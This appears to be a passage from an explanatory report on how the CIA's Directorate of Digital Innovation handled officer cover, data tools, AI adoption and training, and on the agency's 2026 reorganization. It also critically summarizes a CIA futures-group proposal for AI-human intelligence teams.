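Brennan did not define "digital tradecraft" when he made the DDI responsible for its standards. CIA officials have since used that phrase and similar ones for almost everything the directorate did. The CIA's web page on the DDI refers to "digital and cyber tradecraft—essentially the 1s and 0s of the CIA," and the agency's 2024 history of the directorate uses "tradecraft" for open-source work. An official who praises the DDI's tradecraft may therefore be talking about its monitoring of foreign media.

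The parts of the directorate's work that matter to case officers and their sources are hiding officers' identities, giving false identities a believable past, using data to find and assess sources, and training. Officials have said much more about using data than about hiding identities.

### Hiding officers and inventing their histories

Cohen and Brennan said in 2015 and 2016 that the DDI would help protect officers' identities. By 2024 the CIA was saying that the directorate was supplying tools that let officers stay clandestine, but the agency named no tool and gave no example of one working.

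The CIA's *Creating the Future of Intelligence with DDI*, a public story from about the same time, begins with an officer under surveillance in an authoritarian country, much like the scene Burns described to students. It then turns to headquarters, where colleagues use AI to sort the sources' information in a fraction of the usual time. The faster sorting may make the officer's risk more worthwhile, but it doesn't make the meeting any safer. The agency warns that it can't share many details of its latest technology, so the DDI may have had better ways to counter surveillance than the story describes.

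Even less is public about any work on plausible records for cover identities. In 2015 Cohen said the CIA had to work out how to create digital footprints for them. Neither the 2024 story nor the official history mentions the subject. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the agency succeeded. If it did, it would have good reason to keep quiet, because a foreign service that knew how the CIA made such records could start looking for them.

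### Data and training for case officers

Jennifer Ewbank came to the DDI in 2019 from the operational side of the agency, where she had run CIA stations abroad. Her last programming class had used punch cards. In SpyCast's *Digital Innovation and the Next Frontier of Intelligence* (2024), an interview she gave after retiring, she said being a case officer was harder than ever because of "ubiquitous sensing and big data analytics."

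Ewbank said that for decades case officers had done their work and occasionally somebody would "sprinkle technology over the top," but that they now needed data scientists, cyber collectors and open-source specialists involved throughout. DDI teams had worked under her in the field, at several of her stations, but what they did for particular operations is not public.

Some of the protection Ewbank described comes from avoiding clandestine work. If published material can answer a question, no officer has to meet a source about it. She wanted open sources to narrow the range of secrets the CIA had to collect, and the agency's 2024 story also recommends trying them first. This is the most credible public account of how the DDI's data work could have protected sources, since a meeting that never happens leaves no records. But open sources help least with questions about a government's intentions.

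Osiris, the DDI's best-known tool, is part of this open-source work. It summarizes events from large amounts of reporting and lets analysts ask questions about the material through a chatbot. Ewbank dated it to the start of the boom in large language models around 2022, and said that, as far as the agency knew, it was then the most advanced use of such a model in government. Open-source work carried less risk, so staff could experiment and sometimes fail, and she said the experience helped the CIA build tools for its more secure systems. It is not publicly known whether any of those tools find or assess sources.

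A data reform that the CIA began in 2019 could help with that task. It was meant to let every officer with a valid need find intelligence that other parts of the agency held, while keeping the data secure. A case officer looking for someone with access to a foreign ministry might learn that a colleague had already reported on a suitable official. But easier searching also gives more people access to more information about sources, and the agency has not published any assessment of how well it balances access and security.

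By Ewbank's time, the DDI was responsible for teaching digital technology across the whole agency, she told SpyCast. The CIA does not publish what case officers learn about their digital trails or whether the courses are compulsory.

### AI on both sides

Burns had warned that AI could help rival services. Gallina, whom he chose to head the DDI from February 2024, spoke of it mostly as a way to handle too much information. That March she appeared on the agency's podcast with Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's chief artificial intelligence officer. The CIA's notice for the episode, *Spies Supercharged* (2024), includes an unattributed remark that adversaries were investing in AI and that the agency needed to master it in keeping with its ethics and values.

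Gallina's guiding principle was "human-machine teaming", in which AI works through data and people use the results. Executive Gov reported in 2025 that she applied it to every DDI mission, which would include protecting cover. But her example in the CIA's story was the large volume of news published worldwide every minute. She warned that failing to use AI would "diminish our ability to generate insight", which is a concern about analysis.

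People outside the agency have been more specific about what AI could do for case officers. The Cipher Brief's *Why Human Intelligence Matters More in an AI World* predicts that AI will help them choose places to operate, prepare for meetings and persuade foreigners to spy, but will also help local security services anticipate what they will do. The host country probably has the advantage because it controls the cameras and phone networks, while the CIA has to buy or steal its data.

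*The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a paper from the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), proposes using AI to find and handle sources. It calls the new technologies both an "existential challenge" to traditional human intelligence and a "once-in-a-generation opportunity." Mulligan writes that the most advanced AI is already changing how case officers do their jobs. Neither is an official account of what the DDI built.

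### A proposal from the DDI's futures group

*Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025) proposes replacing the intelligence cycle, the sequence of collecting, processing, analyzing and distributing information that agencies have used for more than 80 years. Rachel Grunspan had retired after directing Digital Futures, the part of the DDI that looked for new technology, and Jessica Smith and Elizabeth VanderVeen still worked there as strategists. The article appeared in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, with a notice that it did not represent official views.

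They would have small teams of officers and AI systems carry out all the steps of the cycle at once, sharing information across a network. The teams could act within their missions without asking superiors to approve each decision.

The change would come in three phases. In the first, AI would automate repetitive tasks, and officers would check its output. In the second, officers would work with AI as it combined many kinds of data and generated new data to fill gaps. In the third, AI would monitor world events and help the teams plan influence operations meant to steer an adversary's behavior without direct confrontation.

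In the last phase the article describes, AI "autonomously detects and exploits opportunities" to influence adversaries, yet people are supposed to keep the final decision. The article does not explain at what point a person would step in. Generating data to fill gaps is also risky in intelligence work, because an analyst might mistake generated data for something a source had reported.

Grunspan and colleagues acknowledge that their ideas "rely heavily on substantial advances" in AI's ability to combine large and varied datasets, and on progress in other technologies. They ask for research and development to begin and report no trial. Their article appeared under the heading "Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era" but does not discuss cover or ubiquitous technical surveillance. It mentions "digital identity solutions" as a means of secure collaboration between officers and AI, with no reference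 to false identities.

### Other offices that shared the work

Other parts of the CIA also had a role in protecting officers. According to the CIA's guide to its offices, the Directorate of Science and Technology's mission includes using technology and tradecraft to "enhance and protect operations." This describes a protective duty more directly than most of what the agency has published about the DDI. The Directorate of Operations had its own chief of tradecraft.

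Burns then added a chief technology officer and a Transnational and Technology Mission Center, the CIA announced. Sheetal Patel set up and led the center, which her biography in *Expert Q&A* describes as "dedicated to leveraging emerging technologies for U.S. strategic advantage." The center looked for technologies that could help the agency gather intelligence, according to The Record's *CIA director quietly elevated agency's cyber espionage division*.

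Because so many offices were involved, part of the DDI's job was to connect them. An insider's account in The Cipher Brief's *Ignore the Threat of Russian Intelligence Operations at Your Own Peril* describes its enduring mission as integrating the agency's "human, technical, and digital operations at scale." This overlap makes it hard to credit or blame the DDI for how well officers stayed hidden. An officer who met a source safely in 2022 might have depended on equipment from Science and Technology, a plan from Operations and advice from the DDI.

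### Complaints about the CIA's pace

Several people who worked on these problems inside the CIA think it moved too slowly. Ewbank told SpyCast that by 2015 the agency "kind of woke up" to what digital technology was doing to the outside world. As head of the DDI, she argued that inaction was one of the agency's biggest risks. She told colleagues that if the agency kept spending, say, $100 million a year on a system that had been useful in 1995, it was actively deciding not to build what it needed next.

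Some of Ewbank's technologists worried more about whether a new system was secure and whether the contract would deliver. They had a point about protecting sources, since the CIA's badly designed communications websites had helped Iran and China break up the agency's networks. She accepted that systems had to be secure but also wanted them delivered quickly.

Grunspan and colleagues warn that intelligence agencies could fall behind adversaries who are more willing to abandon old ways of working. In a column copied by Station HYPO, Ignatius describes Aaron Brown, whose company sells AI, as one of a small group of former spies trying to reinvent American intelligence for an age of constant surveillance. Ewbank has also moved to the private sector, but she was making her case before she left office.

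The CIA's current leaders largely agree with the complaint and say they are fixing the problem. Ratcliffe said in June 2026 that buying a new technology for the whole agency used to take an average of up to 24 months, followed by at least nine months of security assessment. He aimed to complete most purchases within six months. FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI* reported that the agency had introduced a new purchasing framework earlier in the year, and Ratcliffe credited the changes with nearly 400 acquisitions in six months.

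The number of purchases is a good answer to the general charge of slowness, but it does not show whether any of them helped a case officer stay hidden. Ratcliffe also did not explain how much of the time saved came from shorter security assessments. Assessing office software quickly may do little harm, but a missed flaw in a tool for contacting sources could get them killed.

### The 2026 reorganization

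In October 2025, several months before the DDI lost its name, Ratcliffe took the Center for Cyber Intelligence, which housed the directorate's hackers, out of the DDI and made it a mission center. Its head reports directly to him, and it has priority access to money and staff. The Record reported that the CIA told Congress about the change but did not immediately announce it publicly, and that other offices had absorbed the work of Burns's technology mission center.

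In his speech of June 30, 2026, Ratcliffe said that the new Directorate of Mission Systems would concentrate on "core functions like cybersecurity and advanced data and infrastructure services." The agency was also starting what he called an aggressive data sprint to standardize its data, connect its separate holdings and train officers to use the results.

FedScoop describes the cyber center as taking on the offensive duties that the DDI gave up. The center had been doing that work inside the DDI since 2015, so the move mainly changed its rank and reporting line.

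| Work in the DDI in 2024 | Where it went |
|---|---|
| Information technology and data | Directorate of Mission Systems |
| Defense of the CIA's networks | Directorate of Mission Systems |
| Offensive cyber operations | Mission Center for Cyber Intelligence |
| Open-source intelligence | Outside Mission Systems; new home not public |
| Standards of digital tradecraft, including help with cover | Not public |

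In its 2024 history, the CIA said that putting offensive and defensive cyber work in one directorate had improved integration and coordination. Ratcliffe's reorganization separated them, with offensive work (the "sword") in the cyber center and defensive work (the "shield") in Mission Systems. He did not say what had been wrong with keeping them in one directorate. The two can still work together, because mission centers draw staff from across the agency.

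Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, defended the changes at a cybersecurity conference on September 8. He said the cyber center's new status let the agency give cyber work more priority and resources, according to *CIA's Michael Ellis says cyber intelligence is changing how the agency operates* (Otto, 2026). As an example, he cited American special operations forces' capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, which he said "was only made possible" by intelligence built on cyber operations. He gave no details of how the center had located Maduro, so outsiders can't judge how much it contributed. He said Mission Systems was meant to deliver technology to the workforce "rapidly and efficiently."

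### Who protects cover now

Ratcliffe's speech did not mention cover, nor did FedScoop's report on it or Otto's account of Ellis's remarks. Ratcliffe was addressing technology companies, so his silence on the subject does not show that the agency had stopped working to protect cover or given that work less priority.

The CIA's website also does not show whether the Directorate of Mission Systems inherited the DDI's role in protecting cover, because its page on the DDI was plainly out of date. A copy stored on August 13, six weeks after the speech, still used the old name, promised tools that would keep officers clandestine, and listed offensive cyber among the directorate's priorities. The CIA's leadership page, in a copy stored on July 28, already named both the Directorate of Mission Systems and the Mission Center for Cyber Intelligence.

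Most of the responsibility for protecting cover probably lies with the Directorates of Operations and of Science and Technology, which already shared it. Ratcliffe did not say he was changing either one. Mission Systems could still supply the data and computing they need. The cyber center also has an interest in cover because, as The Record noted, some of its hacking requires recruiting a source or sending an officer somewhere dangerous. Ratcliffe said more officers would have to become as comfortable with computer code as with handling sources, but not who would teach them to manage their digital trails.
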